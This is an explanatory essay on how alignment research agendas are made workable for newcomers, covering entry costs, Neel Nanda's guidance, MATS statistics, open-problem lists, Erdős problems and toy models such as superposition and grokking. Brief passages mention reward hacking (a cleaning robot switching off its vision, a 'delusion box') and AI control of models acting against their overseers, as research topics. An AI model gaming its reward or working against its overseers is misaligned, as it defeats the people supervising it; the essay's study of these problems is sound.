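# How alignment research agendas are made workable for newcomers

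## What a newcomer to alignment research lacks

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It is a branch of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from such systems. Alignment work ranges from experiments on today's language models to mathematical theories of agents that nobody has built. Most of it belongs to a research agenda, a set of connected questions and methods that a group believes would help solve a larger problem if worked through. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, for example, examine a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs.

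To make these agendas easier to join, researchers publish lists of open problems, small test systems, shared code, benchmarks and clearer explanations of older papers, and programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp pair newcomers with mentors. A newcomer is anyone starting in the field without its background knowledge, tools or contacts, whatever their experience elsewhere. The term includes undergraduates as well as physics professors who have never studied the inside of a language model.

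The agendas are hard to enter partly because the field is young and few universities teach it. Much of the work comes out as blog posts, reports and workshop papers, which a search of the main conferences will miss. For example, whole organisations work on AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of a model that may be acting against its overseers, but only nine of the 2,328 AI safety papers accepted by the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2026 are about control. Newcomers also face a backlog of poorly explained ideas, which some researchers call research debt.

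People in the field also disagree about what they are doing. Interpretability researchers have no agreed definition of their subject. Some hope to reverse-engineer a network completely. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors newcomers through MATS, used to share that hope, but by 2025 he had given it up in favour of partial understanding that is good enough to be useful. An outsider reading the older papers cannot tell which lines of work researchers have since dropped, and Nanda reports often meeting newcomers who are still working on them. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), describes the same problem for applicants to research posts, who mostly had to read through mentors' pages and guess the agenda behind each project.

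### Five parts of the entry cost

The entry cost is the time, money and help that a newcomer needs before producing a first useful result. It has five parts:

- background knowledge, which covers the mathematics, the machine learning and the earlier results that a project takes for granted;
- tools, meaning the code, models and computing power for running an experiment;
- a question of the right size, which a beginner can finish in days or weeks and still learn something from;
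- feedback on whether one is right;
- research taste, the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing and which results to believe.

Nanda's guide for people entering mechanistic interpretability, last revised in September 2025, puts these in order. He assumes the newcomer knows some Python and introductory machine learning. The newcomer then spends at most a month on basics: learning enough linear algebra to think in vectors and matrices, writing a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) from scratch, and learning a few standard techniques and one software library for running them. Nanda sets the limit because he sees academically minded people spend months reading before they write any code. He tells newcomers to move on after a month even though they will not feel ready.

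Beginners next spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. Nanda advises them to borrow a question rather than look for an original one, for instance by reproducing a published result and then trying it on a newer model. After each project, they spend at least an hour reviewing what worked and what they would do differently. After this stage, they move to sprints of one or two weeks and decide at the end of each whether to continue or switch. They switch by default, and continue into a longer project only if a sprint went unusually well.

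The order follows from a claim about learning. People improve at a skill by trying it and finding out how they did, so they improve fastest where the answer comes back soonest. Nanda sorts research skills on that basis:

| How long feedback takes | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging an experiment; reading the result of a single experiment |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
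| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to abandon a direction; spotting a bad idea before working on it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Someone who runs ten experiments a day gets feedback on their code about two hundred times in a working month, but may wait that whole month, or several, to find out whether the idea behind the experiments was any good. Newcomers who start with ideas therefore start where they learn least from practice. Nanda advises beginners not to worry about developing their own research taste for a while and to rely on someone else's.

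Fast feedback can still mislead, because an experiment can run without an error and give a false result. For example, open language models differ in the markers they use around a user's message. If a newcomer uses the wrong ones, the model behaves slightly worse and the results are corrupted, without any warning. Nanda counts noticing such bugs, and noticing when a result does not support the claim based on it, among the skills that take longer to learn. He also warns that people tend to become confident in their ideas well before they can recognise the bad ones.

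Nanda's scheme suits the agenda he wrote it for, mechanistic interpretability, which needs little computing power, has plenty of teaching material and allows an experiment every few minutes. He calls it unusually easy to learn alone. Someone working on a mathematical theory of agency may have no experiments to run, which leaves the top row of the table nearly empty.

Each of the devices that researchers have built for newcomers claims to supply one or two of the five parts.

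| Device | What it is | What it claims to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Open-problem list | A published set of unsolved questions, often with difficulty ratings, for others to take up | A question of the right size |
| Toy model | A system small or simple enough to study completely, used to learn about larger ones | A question of the right size; feedback, because the researcher can check an answer against the whole system |
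| Starter codebase | Shared software, often with exercises, for running standard experiments | Tools, and some background knowledge |
| Benchmark | A fixed task with public data and an agreed score | Feedback |
| Distillation | A rewriting of existing research that takes less effort to understand (machine learning has an unrelated technique of the same name) | Background knowledge |

Research taste is missing from the right-hand column, although the devices partly substitute for it. Whoever compiles a list of problems has already judged them worth solving, so a newcomer who picks one benefits from that judgement without learning to make it. Similarly, a benchmark shows whether a score went up, but not whether it was worth raising.

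Employers seem to value taste most. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, and taste emerged as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate, though this finding rests on impressions rather than counts. A little quantitative evidence suggests that taste is separate from technical skill. In the selection round analysed in MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026), 393 applicants assessed an invented research direction. Their scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with a composite score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills, yet both scores weakly predicted whom mentors would shortlist. If one shortlisted and one rejected applicant are picked at random, the taste score ranks the shortlisted one higher about 63 per cent of the time and the composite about 62 per cent, compared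 with 50 per cent by chance. The true correlation is probably a little higher than 0.03, because nearly everyone who took the test had already passed a cut on the composite, which narrowed the range of composite scores. A single exercise about an imaginary project is also a limited measure of a skill that takes months or years to acquire.

AI tools have helped newcomers more with background knowledge and code than with the other things they lack. Nanda wrote in 2025 that language models often beat novices at interpretability but struggle to beat experts, which makes them good tutors, and he credited better models with a good share of the improvement he saw in his own MATS fellows over six months. But people MATS interviewed said that experienced engineers notice and correct poor design in AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and build on it. Their organisations expected to need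 fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with judgement. If they are right, the devices in the table help most with the things that were becoming easier for newcomers anyway.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones (2005) gives a general explanation of why research gets harder to enter as knowledge accumulates in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*. Each generation has to learn more of what earlier generations discovered before it can add anything new. Innovators can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or by specializing more narrowly, which makes them dependent on colleagues who know the rest. Either response reduces what one person can do alone.

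Jones tested the argument on a large set of US inventors and their patents. As the argument predicts, the age at first invention rose over time, inventors became more specialised and teams grew larger. In fields with deeper existing knowledge, teams were larger and inventors more specialised, but the age at first invention hardly differed between fields.

*Against the Burden of Knowledge* questions the wider conclusion that ideas are becoming harder to find. It points out that slow productivity growth has other possible causes: new ideas may face more obstacles on the way to becoming products, or scientific institutions may waste the extra resources they receive. But this dispute is about whole economies, and people on either side can still believe that a newcomer to a particular field has a lot to learn.

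The burden hardly seems to apply to a field as young as alignment. A month spent on the basics is short compared with a doctorate. In an earlier guide, Nanda and Smith say that people greatly overestimate the core skills they need. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that his own rapid rise was mostly luck, because he joined interpretability when it was tiny, and in a small field that is growing fast a person can very quickly become one of the most experienced.

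I would not lean too hard on that

 case. It describes someone who arrived early, and later arrivals find more to read and more people ahead of them. The month of basics also sits on top of years of mathematics and programming, so alignment inherits the burden of machine learning even where its own stock of knowledge is small. And Jones's comparison between fields gives no reason to expect people to start younger in a shallow one. It suggests smaller teams and broader researchers.

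Jones's inventors face a long course of study that others have already laid out. A newcomer to alignment has less to study, but the material is poorly ordered, the guides to it compete, and much of the know-how passes only between people who work together. Clear explanations and shared code ought to help more with this disorder than with the amount of material. That amount is growing fast, though, and may be becoming a larger part of the difficulty.

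### The size of the field and of the queue

In September 2025, organisations focused on AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400, including 300 technical staff. Technical staff had grown by about 21 per cent a year since 2010, and at that rate would number somewhat over 700 by late 2026. These rough figures come largely from organisations' websites. They leave out many academics who work on safety outside these organisations, and a number of Chinese institutes.

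In 2019, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted nine AI safety papers, 0.3 per cent of all the papers they accepted. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999, or 8.3 per cent. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so the counts are approximate, but no plausible change to the classification would remove a rise of that size. Most of the growth comes from outside the dedicated safety organisations. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 with a retrievable full text, only 150 had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder.

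Many more people want to enter the field than it has places for. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) reports 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 completed applications over five successive cohorts, the last in summer 2026. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows the 2,203 applicants in that last round who remained after duplicates were removed: 804 reached review by individual mentors, 189 made at least one mentor's ranked list, and 126 (5.7 per cent) received offers. Pivotal, a similar fellowship, reports taking about 3 per cent of applicants and puts the rate for comparable programmes at between 1 and 5 per cent.

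There are fewer applicants than applications, because many people apply to several programmes at once and some apply again in later years. About 26 per cent of the 2026 applicants to MATS had applied to it before (MATS, *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 2026). Even so, fellowships of this kind expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, around three times the field's likely technical staff. Few senior researchers have time to supervise them.

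### Telling whether any of it worked

A productive newcomer is one who later produces research that others in the field use, or who holds a research post in it. Posts are easy to count and come early, but they partly reflect what employers were looking for that year. Use by other researchers is a more direct measure of productivity, but it takes years to show. Studies choose different measures, and a high figure on one is only weak evidence of a high figure on the other.

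Whatever the measure, the evidence has to account for what would have happened to the same person without the list, the tool or the programme. Three recurring faults make this difficult.

Selection is the most serious problem in measuring how much programmes, lists and tutorials help newcomers. A programme that admits one applicant in eighteen picks people with research experience, good references and technical skill. Many of them would have entered the field anyway, so their later success is partly due to how they were chosen. Lists and tutorials have the same problem to a lesser degree, since people who finish a hard set of exercises alone are already unusual. A fairer comparison would follow applicants who only just missed a place. The 63 people whom MATS ranked and waitlisted in 2026 would be a natural group to start with.

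MATS (2026) found that application data explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, and that a coding test which predicted admission had no relation to those ratings. These results don't show that selection is too inaccurate to matter, because mentors rate only the people who were admitted. Those people all cleared a high bar, so the remaining differences among them are small and hard to predict, but there could still be a large gap between them and the people who were turned away.

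A low response rate is easier to reason about, because the range of possible true figures can be calculated. Suppose a programme has 200 alumni, 100 answer its survey, and 80 of those hold research posts. The reported figure is 80 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if none of the non-respondents hold such posts, to 90 per cent, if all of them do. The lower part of that range deserves more weight, since people whose careers went well are more likely to reply. MATS (2026) surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, spread over more than eight cohorts. It treats the results as an upper bound on its effect. Some of the percentages are based on very few people. For example, the figure of 100 per cent working at AI safety organisations in one cohort comes from four respondents.

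The remaining fault is that the causes are self-reported. The same survey asked alumni how the programme had helped them. Thirty-two named greater research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS summarises this as contacts and credentials outweighing skill, although skill was the most common single answer. The summary holds only if the CV, connections and reference answers are added together, and some respondents may have given more than one of them. Even a better count would not show how much the programme helped, because alumni cannot know how the year would have gone without it.

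## Lists of open problems

Researchers write lists of open problems for two purposes. Some want to define a field, so they set out its main problems, explain why each one matters and invite established researchers to work on them. Others want to give beginners a project they can start next week. The problems that define a field are usually much too large for someone's first month in it.

### A list that defines a field

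In 2016 much of the public discussion of AI risk was about hypothetical superintelligent machines, and many machine-learning researchers wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, listed five problems that they considered ready for experiments. They covered only accidents, where a designer has one task in mind and the system does something harmful and unexpected. They thought that extreme scenarios led to imprecise speculation. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that the aim was to ground people's concerns in real machine-learning research.

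Their running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster | The designer's objective leaves out things people care about |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | The robot can satisfy the objective without doing the job |
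| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone, because it cannot ask about every object | The right objective is too expensive to check often |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop | Learning by trial and error does harm along the way |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | The training environment differs from the real one |

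For each problem, Amodei and colleagues suggest several approaches and explain how they might fail. The obvious way to limit side effects is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. The designer subtracts from the robot's reward a penalty that grows with d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the room's current state sᵢ and its starting state s₀. But a robot trained this way would also resist changes made by people. It is better to compare the current state with the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing. The designer must then decide what counts as doing nothing, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

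Another approach is to penalize the robot for how much it could influence its surroundings, using a measure from information theory of how precisely its actions control what happens next. By this measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of influence, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty could also give the robot a reason to smash a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

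*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes first experiments. For side effects, a researcher could build a toy environment in which an agent must move a block past many vases, then test whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. The vases move each round so that the agent cannot memorise a safe route. For reward hacking, the paper suggests environments containing a "delusion box", which lets an agent distort its own perception and so appear to be doing well. A doctoral student in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, could begin with either idea. Someone without that background would still need the tools, a smaller question and probably a supervisor.

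### Who took the five problems up

The influence of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is easiest to trace in the work of its authors and their close colleagues. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Concrete AI safety problems*, mentions that people were already building some of the problems into OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments. In 2017 two of the paper's authors, Christiano and Amodei, worked with others at OpenAI and DeepMind to train agents from human judgements about which of two short clips showed better behaviour. This approach to scalable oversight later became a standard step in training chatbots.

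*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) presents small test environments for eight safety problems, including four of the five in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). It leaves out the fifth, scalable oversight, because that was harder to express as a grid.

The side-effects problem attracted a small group of researchers over several years. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites the 2016 paper and acknowledges Alexander Turner and Stuart Armstrong, who were also publishing on side effects. Turner was then a doctoral student, so at least one early-career researcher was working on the problem. He might have done so without the list, since Armstrong and others had been discussing low-impact agents before the list appeared.

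Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases for work published up to 2019 and found that AI safety research grew strongly from 2015, the year before the list came out. Most of the growth was in interpretability. There were still few papers on safe exploration, distributional shift and reward hacking, although the researchers expected these topics to grow.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers collected in November 2023. It also found growth from 2016 and attributed part of it to the spread of deep learning. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers in data, a long-standing concern in machine learning. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an agent will accept correction. Both studies miss much of the alignment research that appears only in blog posts. Still,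 if the list had drawn many outsiders to its less familiar problems, some would probably have published in ordinary journals and conferences, and there is little sign of that in these counts.

There is better evidence that the paper gave the field a vocabulary. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the paper's cleaning robot to introduce the subject eight years later. A shared vocabulary helps newcomers search the literature and explain their projects, but it does not give them a project to work on.

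### A list that hands out projects

Neel Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022, mainly for people new to the field who wanted to know where to start. Each post in the series covers one area, such as circuits in language models (groups of internal parts that together carry out a task) or how a network changes during training. The posts begin with Nanda's reasons for caring about the area, then cover practical tips, common mistakes and recommended resources, and then list the problems. Nanda rated every problem for difficulty and starred the ones he found most exciting.

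| Rating | Nanda's description | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| A | A good beginner problem | A few days to two weeks, after learning the basics |
| B | Approachable for beginners, but a substantial project | At least several weeks |
| C | Harder or less clearly defined; not recommended as a first project | Up to two or three months for an intern |
| D | Ambitious, and only a rough idea | No estimate; the researcher must first work out what the project is |

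He called the ratings very rough guesses, particularly the time estimates. They still help beginners, because someone who has never run an interpretability experiment can't tell whether a question will take a week or a year.

Jay Bailey, a reader, soon put the problems into a public tracker, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, where people could record what they had finished and what they were working on. Another reader copied it into a searchable table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which splits the list into 339 numbered entries. About a fifth of them have an A rating. None of the problems on image models or reinforcement learning do, so a beginner interested in those areas has to start with something harder.

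A newcomer can turn Problem 3.1, rated A, into an experiment. The problem is to work out how a small transformer sorts a list of fixed length. Each training example contains a start marker, a few numbers in random order, a middle marker and the same numbers in ascending order. The newcomer writes a short program to generate examples and trains a transformer to predict the numbers after the middle marker. A reasonable first choice is a model with one layer and one attention head, the component that lets a transformer copy information from earlier positions. Lists of four single digits have only 10,000 possible inputs, so the newcomer can easily test the trained model on every one.

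The next step is to guess how the model does it. For instance, after writing a 4, it might find the smallest number in the original list that is larger than 4 and copy it. Nanda's library, TransformerLens, lets the newcomer see which earlier positions the head attends to. If the guess is right and the original list was 4, 6, 2, 9, the head should attend mainly to the 6 just after the model writes 4.

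A good way to test the guess is to try a case where it should fail, such as a list with two 4s. A model that always looks for a larger number would write one 4 and skip the other. If the model sorts such lists correctly, it must be doing something more, and the newcomer learns that an explanation can fit most examples and still be incomplete. The tracker links to one attempt at the problem, called "one attention head is all you need".

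This small project supplies three of the five things a newcomer lacks: a question of the right size, tools from the library, and feedback from the model within minutes. Nanda was less optimistic about the other two. He wrote that research skill is especially hard to gain without mentorship, and that he had limited time to mentor people himself. He advised beginners to count a failed project as a success if they learned a lot from it.

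### What happened to the 200 problems

The searchable table has a column for existing work, meaning completed posts, papers or other documents. In May 2026, only 13 of the 339 problems (about 4 per cent) in its *Card View for COP* had anything in that column.

That figure is too low. A September 2025 version of the original spreadsheet covers the first 98 problems and lists existing work, reported by contributors, for 18 of them. The searchable copy lists work for only nine of those 18. Three of the missing entries link to research papers, which cover graph problems, models trained for several arithmetic tasks, and the simulation of simple automata. Together, the two records list existing work for at least 22 problems, or about 6 per cent of the full list.

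The spreadsheet's 18 entries are unevenly spread:

| Group | Problems covered | With existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 0 |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 6 |
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and addition | 33 | 10 |
| Superposition (first four problems only) | 4 | 2 |

Easy problems were the most likely to have existing work. Seven of the 13 problems with a plain A rating have some, compared with 11 of the other 85. Problems on algorithmic tasks were also more likely to have existing work, perhaps because their correct answers are known in advance, which makes it easier to tell whether an explanation of the model is right. The numbers are small, and the two effects overlap because most of the A-rated problems here are algorithmic. Still, the numbers suggest that beginners used the ratings roughly as Nanda intended.

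Even the spreadsheet misses important work. Problem 3.20 is to explain Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Both versions of the tracker leave it blank. Yet Nanda himself, with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, found in a 2023 paper that a simple linear method could read each square of the board from the model's internal activity. The method worked as long as it classified each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. This substantially answered the part of the problem about the model's features, though it did not explain the whole model.

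Other blanks in the searchable copy are similar. Problem 6.39 asks whether GPT-3 can spot the pattern in the texts that most activate a neuron. In May 2023, OpenAI published a study that used GPT-4 to describe such patterns for GPT-2's neurons. Problem 6.47 suggests building on Arthur Conmy's work on finding circuits automatically, and Conmy and colleagues published a well-known method for this in 2023. A blank cell therefore means only that nobody reported the work to the tracker's maintainers.

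These examples also show why a fuller count would not settle whether the list helped newcomers. OpenAI's researchers did not need a beginners' list to think of using a language model to explain neurons, and Conmy was already working on automatic circuit discovery when Nanda wrote the problem. The tracker does not record whether its contributors would have done similar work without the list, or what they did next. Some of the existing work is a notebook, a hackathon report or a university course project, and any of these might have started a research career or led to no further research.

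The count also leaves out people who learned from a problem but never posted a result, though Nanda would have considered that a success. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation with its own interpretability team, wrote in 2024 that lists like Nanda's had been very useful to people entering the field. Apollo was well placed to notice this, but it gave no figures.

### Why project lists go out of date

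In July 2024, about a year and a half after the first post, Nanda added a warning that the list was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. He noted, for example, that it did not mention sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Sparse autoencoders had become one of the field's main tools since he wrote the list.

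Five of the sign-ups in the spreadsheet came after Nanda's warning. One person signed up in April 2025 to study how a transformer does five-digit addition, although that row already linked to an explanation from October 2023.

Some of the problems became outdated because they were so specific. Naming a model, a paper and a technique saves a beginner weeks of preparation, but it also ties the question to the tools of that time. For example, three of Nanda's problems concern a chat model that a group called CarperAI had not yet released. Other problems lost their value because somebody solved them, and the easiest tend to be solved first.

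A listed problem can remain unsolved after researchers stop caring about the answer, and a newcomer can't tell from the wording that this has happened. After a year or two, even the person who compiled the list may no longer think the problem is worth solving.

Apollo Research's interpretability team published a list of project ideas for others in 2024, partly because Nanda's list had aged and partly because the team had more ideas than it could carry out. Most concern sparse autoencoders or transcoders, a related tool that imitates the computation inside a layer. One project would test whether shuffling the data matters when training a sparse autoencoder. Another would measure how well ordinary Python code could reproduce a small language model's behaviour if it contained every rule that researchers can find in the model.

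The Apollo ideas have no difficulty ratings, and many are written for readers who know the recent literature. But each one names the person who proposed it, and the team invited readers to get in touch. A newcomer who gets stuck therefore knows whom to ask, which may help more than a rating would.

This list also became outdated quickly. In March 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and the team moved away from basic research on them. Someone who had spent the previous six months improving sparse autoencoders would still have learned how to run experiments, but fewer people might have been interested in the results. Nanda has since published shorter lists of ideas, including experiments on the written reasoning of newer models, for people applying to work with him through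 MATS. Revising a short list for each round of applicants is easier than maintaining one with 339 entries.

### Lists for people already in the field

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a review for a different reader. It shares only its title with the searchable tracker. Its nearly thirty authors include Nanda and several of the people behind the Apollo ideas. The review covers weaknesses in current methods, the use of interpretability for practical goals such as monitoring AI systems, and the field's relationship with society.

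One listed problem concerns probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect information in a model's internal activity. A probe may succeed because the information is correlated with something else, even if the model never uses that information. This problem will probably outlast any particular model or software library, but it is far too broad for a first project. A newcomer would have to choose one probe in one model, find a way to change the information it detects and test whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Doing that unaided takes much of the skill that a beginners' list is supposed to make unnecessary.

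The review is most useful to people who can narrow a large question to a manageable project, such as a doctoral student choosing a thesis topic with a supervisor, or an experienced researcher moving from another part of machine learning. Funders can use it to find gaps in the research. For a complete beginner, it works better as an overview of the subject than as a source of projects.

Anthropic's alignment researchers published a list of recommended research directions in January 2025 that falls somewhere in between. It covers more than interpretability, including measuring whether a model is aligned, monitoring models that may be working against their overseers, and making safeguards withstand deliberate attack. It also includes scalable oversight, which Amodei and colleagues listed among their five problems nearly nine years earlier. The list explains why each direction matters and describes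 some possible approaches, but mostly leaves the reader to design the project. It helps newcomers looking for a job by showing what a major employer wants to see. But it also reflects that employer's view of the problem, and other alignment researchers would choose different directions.

### The Erdős problems

Mathematicians have been posing problems for others to solve for much longer than alignment researchers have. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand in papers, lectures and conversation. He offered prizes of about $25 to $10,000 for solving some of them, and later contests in alignment have offered similar rewards.

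Erdős was also known for matching problems to people. Over lunch, he once asked Lajos Pósa, then about twelve, to show that any n + 1 different whole numbers from 1 to 2n include two with no common factor greater than 1. Before finishing his soup, Pósa answered that two of the numbers must be consecutive, and consecutive numbers never share such a factor. Erdős already knew the answer, so this was an exercise rather than an open problem, and he could choose it to suit the boy in front of him. A published list cannot be adjusted to each reader, and difficulty ratings are a crude substitute.

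Professional mathematicians solved most of the famous Erdős problems, often after years of work. Endre Szemerédi proved in 1975 that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains evenly spaced sequences of every length, and Terence Tao settled another well-known Erdős problem in 2015. Younger people sometimes succeeded too. In 2022, while a doctoral student at Oxford, Jared Lichtman proved Erdős's conjecture on primitive sets, which are sets of numbers where none divides another. But he had started on the subject as an undergraduate under an expert and spent about four years on it, so his success is at least as much evidence for the value of good supervision as for the value of a good list.

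Erdős's problems were scattered through his papers for decades. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that collects them, with the status of each and references to related work. A place for discussion came later. The site made obscure problems much easier to find and let people report partial progress and correct mistakes. Nanda's tracker had a similar purpose, but people never updated it enough to show reliably which problems remained open.

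Bloom's site was also missing some known solutions. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers that solved them. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. The searches were still useful because they corrected the list, and the same kind of search could have filled in the Othello-GPT entry in the interpretability tracker.

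AI systems then began to solve problems that really were open. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a mathematical system from the company Harmonic, solved problem 728 with little human guidance, and a computer checked the proof. AI solved many more over the following months. Tao pointed out that the early successes were mainly on problems that few people had seriously tried. Some of the people running the models were students or amateurs, who could now contribute to research mathematics without the years of training that Lichtman had needed.

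Few people have tried to solve many of the A-rated interpretability problems, and a good part of each answer can be checked by running code. An AI agent can do the sorting experiment much faster than the few days to two weeks that Nanda allowed. A newcomer who posts the result today tells the field little that it couldn't easily find out, and gives an employer less evidence of ability than the same result would have in 2023. The project may still be worth doing as practice if the newcomer does the thinking, as when mathematics students prove theorems whose proofs are already in the textbook.

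A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but there is no equivalent check for an explanation of how a neural network works. An agent may propose a mechanism that passes every test it ran and is still wrong, just as the simple sorting rule would pass if nobody tried a list with repeated numbers. Beginners can contribute by designing the test that exposes such an error, or by finding out whether somebody has already answered the question. For that they need a list that records previous attempts and why they failed, which takes more upkeep than Nanda's volunteers could give.

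## Toy models and small test systems

The sorting exercise on Nanda's list suits a beginner because the network trains in minutes and one person can examine the whole network and check every answer. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) gives another reason to study simple arithmetic: researchers already have a good idea of what a sensible solution looks like. Nobody has a comparable solution to check a large language model against.

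DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) was an early attempt to get these advantages for safety problems. Each environment is a small grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent earns reward only for reaching the goal quickly. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts points for trapping the box, so researchers can measure the side effect exactly. Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning agents in the environments, and neither solved them satisfactorily.

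Small systems make results easy to get but harder to interpret. A student could rerun that test on a laptop and see the exact move at which the agent goes wrong. But a programmer could also pass the test by adding a penalty for boxes in corners, without learning anything about side effects in general.

### Two features in one dimension

Interpretability researchers would like each neuron in a network to stand for one thing, but few neurons in language models do, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated subjects. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies one explanation, called superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a horizontal edge in an image or a mention of a particular person in a text. The dimensions are the numbers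 the network uses to represent that input.

They built about the simplest network in which this could happen. It takes a list of feature values x, squeezes the list into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the input, and Wᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, expands the result. The list b holds a constant for each output, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero.

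The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the network stores the single number h = x₁ − x₂ and expands it to the pair (h, −h).

| Input | Stored number h | Before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

One number can record either feature when it appears alone, because the first feature pushes the number up and the second pushes it down. Without ReLU, the input (1, 0) would be reconstructed as (1, −1), as if the second feature were present in a negative amount. ReLU removes this interference by setting the −1 to 0. When both features appear at full strength, they cancel out, and the output is the same as for an input with neither feature.

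Suppose each of the two features appears independently with probability p and, when it appears, takes a value distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. If the network gives its one dimension to the first feature, with W = (1, 0), it loses the second feature whenever it appears, and the average squared error is p/3. With W = (1, −1), it makes errors only when both features appear, which happens with probability p², and the average squared error is p²/3. If each feature appears one time in a hundred, sharing the dimension makes the error a hundred times smaller.

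When two features are always present, sharing space gives an error of 1/3. Storing one exactly and using b to output the average value of the other reduces the error to 1/12. So only rare features can share space, and a newcomer can check the whole argument by hand.

Elhage and colleagues calculated the errors for these arrangements, then trained real networks to see which arrangement they reached. They varied how rare the features were and how much the second one mattered, training ten networks for each combination. The trained networks switched abruptly between storing one feature and storing both, much as the formulas predicted. With five features and two dimensions, the result again depended on rarity. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs like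 the pair above. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Anyone can reproduce that result with a public notebook.

The sixteen people who built this model were at Anthropic and Harvard, and several had been doing interpretability for years. Using the model takes much less experience than inventing it did, and researchers still use it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) makes all the features equally important and studies when a network stores all of them and when it stores only some. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trains versions with 1,000 features to study why larger models perform better. Both papers start from a single line of algebra that a reader can learn in an hour.

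### A network that adds on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, five hours after nine is two. Their version used a clock with 113 hours, so there were only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the pairs and tested it on the rest.

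The network soon memorised its training examples but still got most of the other sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Nanda and colleagues investigated what had changed inside the network and found that it had learned to add numbers by using rotations.

1. The network turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. The whole number k is a frequency, which sets how many times the angle goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to 113.
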